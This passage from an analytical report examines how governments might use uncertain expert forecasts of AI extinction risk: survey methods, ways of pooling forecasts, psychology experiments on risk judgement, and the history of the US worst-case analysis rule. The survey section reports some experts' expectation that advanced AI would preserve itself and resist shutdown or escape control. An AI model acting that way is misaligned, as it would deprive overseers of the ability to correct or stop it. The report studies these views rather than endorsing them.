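Participants can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict others' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for AI. Future participants can now also use the tournament's published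 medians as an obvious guide to what others will answer.

The tournament's report found that few people on either side changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. A government that postpones a decision until the experts agree may therefore wait a very long time. If waiting has any option value, it has to come from new evidence about AI systems, since participants have already debated the existing evidence at length.

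How much the gap between the two groups matters depends on the decision. By the crude arithmetic earlier in the report, a one-year pause that costs 1% of GDP is worth the money if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. That is only about a forty-fifth of the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, so they and the experts could both support the pause. If the pause also delays medicine that would have halved the death rate, it must lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 200 to be worthwhile. The two groups would then have good reason to disagree, because that reduction is larger than the superforecasters' entire estimate but only a sixth of the experts'.

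### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to look for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. The response rate was 10%.

Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own, and they tended to believe that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others thought of it as an agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. This difference may be why argument achieves so little, since someone who thinks of AI as a tool will not be much troubled by a scenario in which it resists being switched off, however carefully a forecaster assigns the probabilities.

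The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that better communication should start with these concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so familiarity may be a result of concern as much as a cause. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Participants in the tournament had months to learn the other side's arguments and mostly kept their views, which is another reason to doubt that explaining these concepts would change many people's minds.

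Experts disagree less about whether catastrophic risks deserve attention. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that a 2% chance of catastrophe is worth working on and that an estimate of 20% is exaggerated.

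### Newer expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Portfolio, its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with a median of 10% among the public. The median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. These forecasts help decision-makers estimate the benefits a pause would forgo, which are larger if AI would otherwise have spread quickly, but they do not include a probability of catastrophe.

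In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts directly about catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, including some that rarely come up in debates about extinction, such as environmental harm and unemployment.

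The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. It rated AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, highest at 21.5%, and put competition between developers or states at 16.6%. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

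Asking about both scenarios improves on the AI Impacts surveys, because a decision-maker needs to know how much a policy would change the danger. But pragmatic mitigations are much milder than a pause, and the panel's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction. Its definition includes any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. A restriction that cost $1 trillion could easily be worthwhile to prevent a million deaths but not to prevent a $100 billion loss, yet both events count towards the same percentage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and warn that their figures are averages of what experts believe, not real-world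 frequencies.

The panel's answers don't give an overall chance of catastrophe either. Adding up the 24 percentages would count some events twice. For example, an AI-assisted bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The answers are consistent with a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from 21.5%, the highest single figure, to 85%, the result if 18 risks at 10% each were completely independent.

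NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says that more than 270 experts assessed "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm in the next five years. Just before that, it reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gives a 10% chance that AI kills everybody, potentially within a decade. Hinton was less definite. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

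The same figure appeared elsewhere that September. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, in a series of interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. The series' makers found their interviewees through their own contacts. These figures and the AI Impacts median refer to different outcomes over different periods, and some are one person's guess, but a legislator could easily have heard "10%" from five sources and taken it for a consensus.

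Asking a chatbot won't provide an independent check on expert surveys. Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, forecasters or other experts, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published human estimates. An official who consults several models is therefore likely to get estimates that repeat the survey results but leave out most of the disagreement among respondents.

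### Turning several forecasts into one

Suppose a government asks five equally credible forecasters for the chance that unrestricted AI causes a disaster. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. There are several ways to pool these answers:

| Method | All five forecasts | Without the 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.3% | 1.65% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.7% |

To get the last row, the government converts each probability into odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 1% becomes 1 to 99. It multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

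In the three-policy example, the government should impose moderate limits if the chance of danger is above 11.1%. If it uses the mean forecast, it imposes them only because of the fifth forecaster. Had that forecaster said 48%, the mean would have been 10.9% and the government would have let developers proceed. A government that uses the median lets them proceed whatever the fifth forecaster says, even 99%.

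The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to forecasts close to zero. If the most optimistic forecaster said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled estimate would drop from 1.9% to 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

No single way of combining forecasts is right for every purpose. If the government thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the right model of the world, it should use the mean, because averaging the expected loss over the five models gives the same result as calculating it at the mean probability. If some forecasters are careless or want attention, that reasoning fails and the median is safer, because no single answer can move it far. However, a well-founded forecast of 50% then has exactly the same effect on the result as a forecast of 6%.

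The choice between mean and median would matter with real data too. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the mean of 18.3% is above the example's break-even point and the median of 10% is below it. An adviser who reports only one of them has partly made the decision, perhaps without noticing.

### Whether these numbers can support policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to be useful in policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for AI extinction.

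One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, but extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people for comparison. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, since no two events are identical, but they are right that extinction caused by AI is extremely unlike past events.

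Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate its probability from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls as asteroid size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves the forecaster's track record, but a good record on elections can't show whether somebody who says 1% should have said one in a million. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

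This weakness affects some decisions much more than others. A government with a break-even probability of 11.1% proceeds whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. But if a government is considering a pause that is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 1 in 12,000, its decision depends on which estimate is right, because a 1% risk is large enough to justify the pause and a one-in-a-million risk is not.

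Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster will err upwards. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and researchers also have a motive to think well of their own field, which could lower their estimates. The superforecasters, who should lean towards worry if this argument is right, gave much lower estimates than the AI experts.

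Finally, they argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that stops companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and a forecaster's 10% estimate is a weak one.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and he sees no reason to wait for them with AI. This is a good answer to anyone who wants regulators to ignore risks they can't quantify. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to the use of a particular kind of number and acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may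 come too late.

Tokson also thinks forecasters can build an estimate by multiplying the chances of separate steps. They can judge the chance of superhuman AI from the games and tests in which machines already beat people, the chance of misalignment from systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and the chance of extinction from what humans and invasive species have done to other animals. These precedents show that each step is possible, but not how often it happens, so forecasters who use this method can still end up as far apart as the 1 in 8 and 1 in a million in the earlier example.

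Tokson's main argument is that policymakers facing such uncertainty should follow maximin, which needs no probabilities. But he applies it only to "nontrivial" risks, and to show that AI qualifies he cites a survey in which a majority of experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. His argument therefore still depends on the disputed estimates. In the 2023 survey, a majority gave that answer only when the question asked about losing control. His case is strongest for the measure he defends, a California bill that sets basic safety requirements for the largest developers, because almost any decision rule would support inexpensive precautions. It doesn't extend to a long pause, which could forfeit enormous benefits.

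However, the unreliability of forecasts also weakens the case for leaving developers unrestricted. A government that lets them proceed because nobody can prove the danger is acting as if the probability were below its break-even point, and it has no better evidence for that than its critics have for an estimate of 10%. It also owes an explanation to the people who would die in a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the state needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. Many people accept that principle, but it is a view about the proper role of government, and the unreliability of forecasts does not establish it.

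Officials can still use unreliable risk estimates to decide on a policy if its break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe at which its expected benefits equal its costs, is outside the credible range. Otherwise, the decision depends on how much weight they choose to give the pessimists, and they should say so openly.

### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts of extinction, and so far many of them have been too slow. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The 27-year estimate now looks much too long, although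 not every old problem is as hard as a Millennium Prize problem.

The researchers have also kept moving their dates earlier. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 survey. Forecasters who respond fully to new evidence should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

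Forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of catastrophe don't reliably move together, so experts who underestimate the pace of progress may not be underestimating the danger. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people moved 13 years closer, while the median chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and the mean barely rose, from 15.7% to 16.2%. A catastrophe would take more than capable AI. Rapid progress is a reason to raise the risk estimate because it leaves less time to make systems safe, but it could also give researchers better tools for making them safe.

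A perfect record of forecasting AI benchmark results would show skill at predicting what AI can do, but not whether a very capable system would escape control or whether people could then stop it. A 10% forecast of extinction by 2100 is also consistent with any number of uneventful years before then.

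## Experiments on how people and officials use conflicting risk estimates

A legislator who hears several estimates of the danger from AI has to combine them into a single judgement. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how people do this for pollution, climate change and development aid. In some of these experiments, laypeople gave too much weight to the most alarming estimate. Officials were slower to change their beliefs, and some paid more attention to good news than to bad.

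### A high estimate and a low one

Suppose two laboratories study the same polluted town. One estimates that living there causes 100 cases of cancer per million residents, and the other estimates 200. To find out how people combine the two figures, a researcher can ask them what undisputed risk would be just as bad. Someone who answers 150 gives the laboratories equal weight. Someone who answers 180 gives the high estimate a weight of 0.8:

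weight on the high estimate = (undisputed risk − low estimate) / (high estimate − low estimate)

In one experiment, researchers asked 646 adults from the Greensboro area of North Carolina to imagine moving to a new area. The participants read two studies that gave different estimates of the risk of nerve disease there or, in another version, of lymph cancer. The researchers told them that both estimates were lower than the risk where they already lived, so that nobody would be reacting to an increase in danger.

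In 1997, the economist Kip Viscusi reported surveys in which people learned about environmental risks sensibly in many respects, but put "inordinate weight" on the high estimate when two sources disagreed. He found the same reaction to government and industry sources, so distrust of business doesn't explain it. Viscusi, Magat and Huber found the same tendency in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999), particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers gave the high estimate less weight than non-smokers did.

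Giving more weight to the higher estimate is sometimes reasonable. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) point out in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples, which nobody has for a novel risk. For example, a study that finds no cases among 1,000 residents can't rule out a risk of 3 in 1,000, so a low estimate based on it offers little reassurance.

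A cautious person who thinks underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it has a reason to choose a safer policy, but not to believe a higher estimate. Someone who does both counts the same worry twice. Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 1% and 20%. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of 10.5%, just below the 11.1% at which the government in the three-policy example would impose limits. Giving the higher figure a weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 16.2%, so the government would impose limits even before applying any cautious rule.

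### Vivid outcomes and small probabilities

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that a worst case can also dominate people's judgment when it arouses strong emotion, because they then tend to neglect its small probability. They may know the probability and still react only to the outcome.

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) compared emotionally appealing prizes with plainer ones, such as cash. Participants preferred the plainer prize when both were certain, but the emotionally appealing one when they had only a small chance of winning.

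This reversal is hard to explain if people multiply a prize's value by its probability, because anyone who values the cash more than the kiss should also value a 1% chance of the cash more than a 1% chance of the kiss. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that feelings change how people treat the probability. When an outcome is vivid, the change from impossible to barely possible matters a great deal to people, and further increases in probability matter much less.

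In experiments on fear, people seem to give little weight to probability. People who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove a risk that was ten times larger. Others demanded about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1% or 100%. If legislators reacted to the risk of extinction in this way, experts' disagreement over whether it was 0.1% or 10% would hardly affect their decisions.

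However, when Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment on prizes in 2018, they found a small effect in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87. If half the participants had chosen the exciting prize when it was certain, that ratio would mean about 47% chose it when it was a long shot, whereas the theory predicts a rise. The repeat was part of Many Labs 2, a project that reran published psychology experiments with many different samples. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as a failure.

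A companion experiment concerned amounts of money instead of probabilities. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists a replication by Feldman and Tam (2021) with mixed results. A gift's monetary value again mattered less to people when the gift was music books than when it was cash, but the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in their answers.

The failed replication was about attractive prizes, so it doesn't refute Sunstein's claim about fear, but it removes much of the support for the general theory behind that claim. Responses to arsenic and shocks may also have barely varied with the probability because people who see only one probability can't tell whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot. Probability neglect is a reasonable hypothesis about how legislators respond to an extinction scenario, but the evidence is too weak to assume it.

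A better-replicated finding about how people judge costs comes from an experiment in 2000. People who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, even though nothing about its benefits had changed, and the other way round. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) repeated the experiment in two large studies and again found a strong negative relationship between the two judgements, across three technologies.

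A worst-case forecast could therefore change how people judge AI's benefits as well as its dangers. A reader who finds the forecast frightening may also conclude that AI's benefits are small and that society would lose little by pausing development. Likewise, someone excited about new medicines may underrate the danger. Giving people a separate estimate of what a pause would sacrifice might correct this, but they could also discount it if it doesn't fit their overall feeling about the technology.

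### Climate policymakers betting on unknown odds

The experiments described so far mostly involved laypeople. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested how officials respond to unknown probabilities by offering bets to 80 people from 49 countries at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Of the 80, 43 were negotiators. Most of the others worked for non-governmental organisations or in research, so the term "policymaker" fits some of them only loosely.

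Each participant chose a colour, red or black, and then chose which of two urns to draw a ball from. One urn always held 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other varied:

| Alternative to the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mixture | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
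| A coin toss decides whether the balls are all red or all black | 24 | 41 | 15 |

Participants picked their own colour, so they had no reason to expect worse than an even chance from any urn. The 46 people in the top row, 57.5% of the sample, therefore showed ambiguity aversion. It was less common among these officials than among 189 university students, the usual participants in such experiments, 70.4% of whom showed it.

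The bet on the two experts most resembles the AI debate. Anyone who believed both experts faced a chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Under the alpha rule, the 41 people who avoided that urn gave the worst case a weight above one half, and the 16 who preferred it gave it a weight below one half. The bets don't measure how far above or below one half these weights were. An official with an alpha of 0.6 and one with an alpha of 0.9 would choose the same urn, but in the three-policy example the first would impose moderate limits and the second would order a pause.

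Berger and Bosetti argue that the aversion is a real preference, not a failure to work out the odds. They point to participants who disliked unknown odds but correctly treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to the 50–50 urn. This holds for 17 of the 28 non-negotiators who were not indifferent between the known and unknown mixtures, but for only 7 of the 30 negotiators. Confusion about two-stage odds is therefore harder to rule out among the negotiators, who have the most say over the treaty.

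The stakes were also small, since a correct bet won €50 and only about 1 participant in 50 played for real money. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that relatively little evidence links urn bets to behaviour outside the laboratory. They think ambiguity aversion would justify deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. For AI, the implication depends on which policy has the more uncertain odds. An official who dislikes unknown odds might favour a pause because nobody knows how dangerous AI is, or oppose one because nobody knows what China would do in the meantime.

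### How negotiators used climate forecasts

At the same conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how officials respond to an actual forecast (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). They interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries. Roughly half were negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation.

Participants first estimated the probability of each of four ranges of warming by 2100 if countries carried out their existing pledges: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. The interviewer then showed them one possible path for future emissions and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. Participants gave their four probabilities again, assuming that emissions would follow that path. Unless they knew something the modellers didn't, the sensible answer was to repeat the models' distribution.

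Only 19% of participants adopted the models' forecast almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the new answers were closer to the participants' first guesses than to the forecast. A comparison group of more than 100 MBA students, who were preparing to play country delegates in a simulated negotiation, started with similar beliefs but moved further. About a quarter of them adopted the forecast.

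Stubbornness is one explanation, and participants who were more confident in their first answers did tend to end up further from the forecast. Negotiators may also have hesitated to contradict their countries' positions. Some participants may have doubted that emissions would follow the path shown and answered a different question from the one the interviewer asked. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Officials' stated probabilities were also rough. Only 18% of participants gave four numbers that added up to 100%, and Bosetti and colleagues had to rescale the rest.

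The interviewer presented the models in one of three ways, chosen at random. Some participants saw a box covering the middle 90% of projections, with a line at the mean. Others saw the same box plus a dot for each model that fell outside it. The rest saw a dot for every model.

Showing every model made officials more likely to move their answers towards the forecast, whereas adding only the outliers made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging for anyone presenting the full range of AI forecasts to a committee. However, there was no such benefit for warming above 4°C, the worst case in the study, and the benefit disappeared when Bosetti and colleagues measured the overall distance between an official's four answers and the forecast. The format made no difference to the students' answers, so a chart that helps officials may not help other audiences.

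These officials did not abandon their own views when they saw a new projection. But they had worked on climate change for years, and the projection summarised mainstream science. A legislator who has never thought much about AI has weaker opinions, and a single striking forecast may sway them more easily.

### Good news and wide margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how officials respond to both the direction and the precision of evidence. They ran experiments at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees took part. These participants included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Vivalt and Coville also recruited staff at the two banks' headquarters.

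Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a development programme, saw results from evaluations of it, and then did the same again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the estimated effect and its confidence interval, the range that indicates how precise the estimate is. They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with an existing belief. In the simplest case, it gives the distance to move towards a new result as

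share of the distance = variance of own belief / (variance of own belief + variance of the new result)

where variance is the square of the usual measure of spread. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, and a new study finds 6. If the study is exactly as uncertain as the official's belief, she should move half of the way, to 4. If its margin of error is three times as wide, its variance is nine times as large, and she should move only a tenth of the way, to 2.4. An official who moves to 3 in both cases reacts too little to the precise study and too much to the vague one.

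Participants were relatively insensitive to the width of the confidence intervals and became overconfident. Their own ranges for the true effect were 31% narrower than Bayes' rule would give. They also adjusted their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% greater than the evidence warranted.

The biases did not differ significantly between officials, aid staff and researchers. Officials started out expecting larger effects and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

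This preference for good news seems to contradict Viscusi's finding that people overweight the high estimate of a risk. In *How people update beliefs about climate change*, Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a similar preference in people who doubted man-made climate change and did not favour an international agreement on emissions. These people revised their beliefs when told that warming would probably be milder than expected, but not when told it would be worse.

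Viscusi's participants were judging pollution that might make them ill. The workshop attendees were judging how well development programmes work, and many were involved in such programmes, though not necessarily the ones in the experiment. Which way people err may therefore depend on what they want to be true. A minister promoting a national AI industry would welcome a low estimate of the danger, and a regulator asking for new powers may welcome a study showing that those powers would work. We can't tell from these experiments alone which bias would have more influence on a decision about AI.

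Vivalt and Coville also found that people were more attentive to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Presenting surveys of AI experts this way would be risky, because an official could easily mistake a large number of guesses for strong evidence. A trial of a development programme usually gives a more precise estimate of the effect when it has more participants. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, the 1,321 answers to one question about extinction give a fairly precise estimate only of what those researchers thought, and are very little evidence of how much any of them knew.

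### From individuals to institutions

All of these experiments measure one person's judgement at a time. A ministry or legislature decides after its staff have summarised the evidence, lobbyists have offered their own, and people with different aims have bargained over the result. Each step could reduce an individual bias or make it worse.

Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like the workshop attendees. Staff may filter out an implausible forecast before a minister sees it, but they may also drop the margin of error to save space. Even a minister who weighs evidence perfectly would then start from an overconfident summary.

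Voting and bargaining can also override individual members' views on how cautious to be. If two members of a five-person committee fear the worst case enough to vote for a pause, the other three can still vote it down. But if one of the two is the chair and refuses to bring any other bill to a vote, the committee may accept limits that most members didn't want.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein use the term "action bias" for overreaction to a low-probability risk, and think it is especially likely when decision-makers can get credit for responding. An official who isn't alarmed might support a restriction to get that credit. Sunstein wants institutions to restrain policies based on unfounded fears, but he also thinks governments can use vivid descriptions to draw attention to risks that deserve it.

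*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) came closer to real decisions by working with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to spend their own money on the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after learning the results. Another experiment gave mayors evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers work, and templates for them, to test whether their municipalities would send the letters. A reminder letter is cheap and easy to stop sending, and a mayor can approve one without much opposition. A pause on AI has none of these advantages, so research that persuades mayors to send letters might not persuade officials to support a pause.

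### Setting an AI forecast against a cost

Participants in the experiments above did not have to weigh a worst-case forecast against the stated cost of preventing that outcome. The earlier experiment on graduates' estimates of existential risk shows that wording can change what people believe, but it does not show whether they would then accept a costly restriction.

A direct test would randomly assign participants to at least four groups. Everyone would read about the same one-year pause and say whether they supported it. Two groups would see only a worst-case forecast, and the other two would see that forecast among several milder ones. One group in each pair would also see an estimate of what the pause would cost. Suppose that, without the cost estimate, showing the worst case alone raised support by 20 percentage points compared with showing it among milder forecasts. If the increase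 was only 5 points with the estimate, the cost information would have offset most of the effect. If it was still 20 points, the cost information would not have reduced the effect.

A further test could look for probability neglect by changing the forecast's probability but not its description. The probabilities would have to fall on both sides of the break-even point, which was about 1 in 12,000 in the earlier example of a pause costing 1% of GDP. If the pause would remove the whole danger, a participant could support it at both 0.5% and 5% without neglecting probability, because both are far above that point. Chances of 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 120,000 would be more informative, since someone who weighed the danger against the cost in this way would support the pause only at the higher chance.

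The researchers should also ask participants how beneficial they expect AI to be, to check whether a frightening forecast lowers that estimate and whether the cost information prevents this. Another version could describe the cost as vividly as the catastrophe, such as a rival power using advanced AI to dominate everyone else. If support for the pause then fell sharply, the vividness of an outcome would matter more to participants than whether AI or the restriction caused it.

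Finding enough officials would be difficult. With 217 participants, the number Bosetti and colleagues interviewed in Paris, each of the four groups would have about 54 people. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting that the cost estimate changed the forecast's effect, the change would have to be at least about 38 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, a change of about 9 points would be enough, but a sample that large would probably have to come from the public.

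Researchers could study how groups decide with a smaller number of officials. The officials would first record their choices privately, then read a staff briefing, hear from advocates on both sides and vote in committees. Comparing the votes with the private choices would show whether discussion had made the worst case more or less influential, although the officials would not have to answer to voters for decisions made in an experiment.

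## How governments have used worst-case estimates outside AI

Governments have acted on worst-case estimates for decades. American agencies have used them in environmental reviews and toxic waste clean-ups, and British ministers had to weigh them during the Covid-19 pandemic. A regulation required American agencies to put the worst case in writing for seven years.

### The American worst-case rule

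Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, and to publish the results in an environmental impact statement. Agencies often lack facts they need, such as whether a herbicide causes cancer. From 1979, a regulation told them what to do about such gaps. Its text, which the Council on Environmental Quality (1985) reprinted when it proposed to replace it, took an agency through four steps:

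1. Disclose that the information is missing.
2. Obtain it, if it is essential to the choice and the cost is not exorbitant.
3. Otherwise, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If the project goes ahead, include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case is.

On paper, the rule had agencies consider a worst-case forecast together with its likelihood and the reasons for proceeding. An agency could still approve a project after describing a possible disaster.

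An early court case concerned a planned deepwater port at Galveston, Texas. The government argued that it didn't have to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo because such an accident was so unlikely. In 1983 a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the rule already accounted for low probability by requiring the agency to state how likely the accident was.

Yost (1983), the lawyer who had led the drafting of the rule, defended it the same year in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*. Yost argued that nobody would build a reactor with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, so the disasters worth analysing are the improbable ones, which a minimum probability would exclude. American nuclear regulators had long dismissed the most severe class of accident as too improbable to occur. They began to require agency reviews to consider it only after the rule came in and the Three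 Mile Island plant had such an accident. Yost also thought the burden was light, because fewer than 500 projects a year needed an impact statement and courts had published fewer than five decisions about worst cases in four years.

The council, a White House office, nevertheless came to see the rule as a mistake. It asked for comments, and most of the 161 responses described problems. Many commenters pointed out that an analyst can always make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. The Galveston tanker could lose its cargo during a hurricane, for example, while the clean-up vessels were in dry dock. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, wrote that the rule had no discernible link to the fields that deal with uncertainty, so "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

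The council also objected to a court ruling that required the Bureau of Land Management to prepare an analysis that assumed the herbicides it used on federal forests caused cancer. The bureau protested that this would be guesswork, because no credible data showed that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose.

### What replaced it

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) withdrew the worst-case requirement. Instead, an agency that could not obtain important information had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm using generally accepted scientific methods. It also had to report opposing views that had scientific support.

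The new text still explicitly covered low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was based on credible scientific evidence and was not "pure conjecture". The council had considered setting a minimum probability in 1983 but abandoned the idea after objections like Yost's.

Two useful requirements were dropped along with the worst-case analysis. Agencies no longer had to state how probable a harm was, although the council encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures. They also no longer had to weigh the need for the project against the risk while preparing the statement, because the council thought officials should do that afterwards, when they had all the evidence. That order was sensible, but it meant a statement could contain a well-supported description of a catastrophe without giving its probability or the case for taking the risk.

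The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service estimated that development around the resort might reduce the local mule deer herd by 15%. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%. A lower court had held that if the Forest Service could not make a reasoned assessment of the damage, it had to prepare a worst-case analysis.

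The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It found that the Act itself had never required worst-case analysis, and that the council had good reasons for changing its rule, including the danger of overemphasizing highly speculative harms. The Court added that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones, so once the Forest Service had studied the effects properly, it could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

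Five weeks before the ruling, the supertanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of crude oil. A law journal note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, some environmentalists and legal scholars called for the old rule's return. These accidents show that unlikely disasters happen, but it is much less clear whether a written worst-case analysis would have prevented any of them, because the agencies could have published one and gone ahead anyway.

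The legal scholar Aagaard (2012), in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, opposes bringing back the worst-case requirement. He points out that some scenarios are too unlikely to deserve study, so somebody must still decide which one counts as the worst case. Uncertainty is also so common in environmental planning that agencies could not write a worst case for each instance. Because agencies tend to play down unlikely disasters and a project's opponents tend to concentrate on them, Aagaard expects the two sides to fight over which scenario is the worst case instead of planning for the whole range. He also criticizes the results of the 1986 rule, describing the way agencies and courts have handled uncertainty since then as a "mess".

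### The present rules

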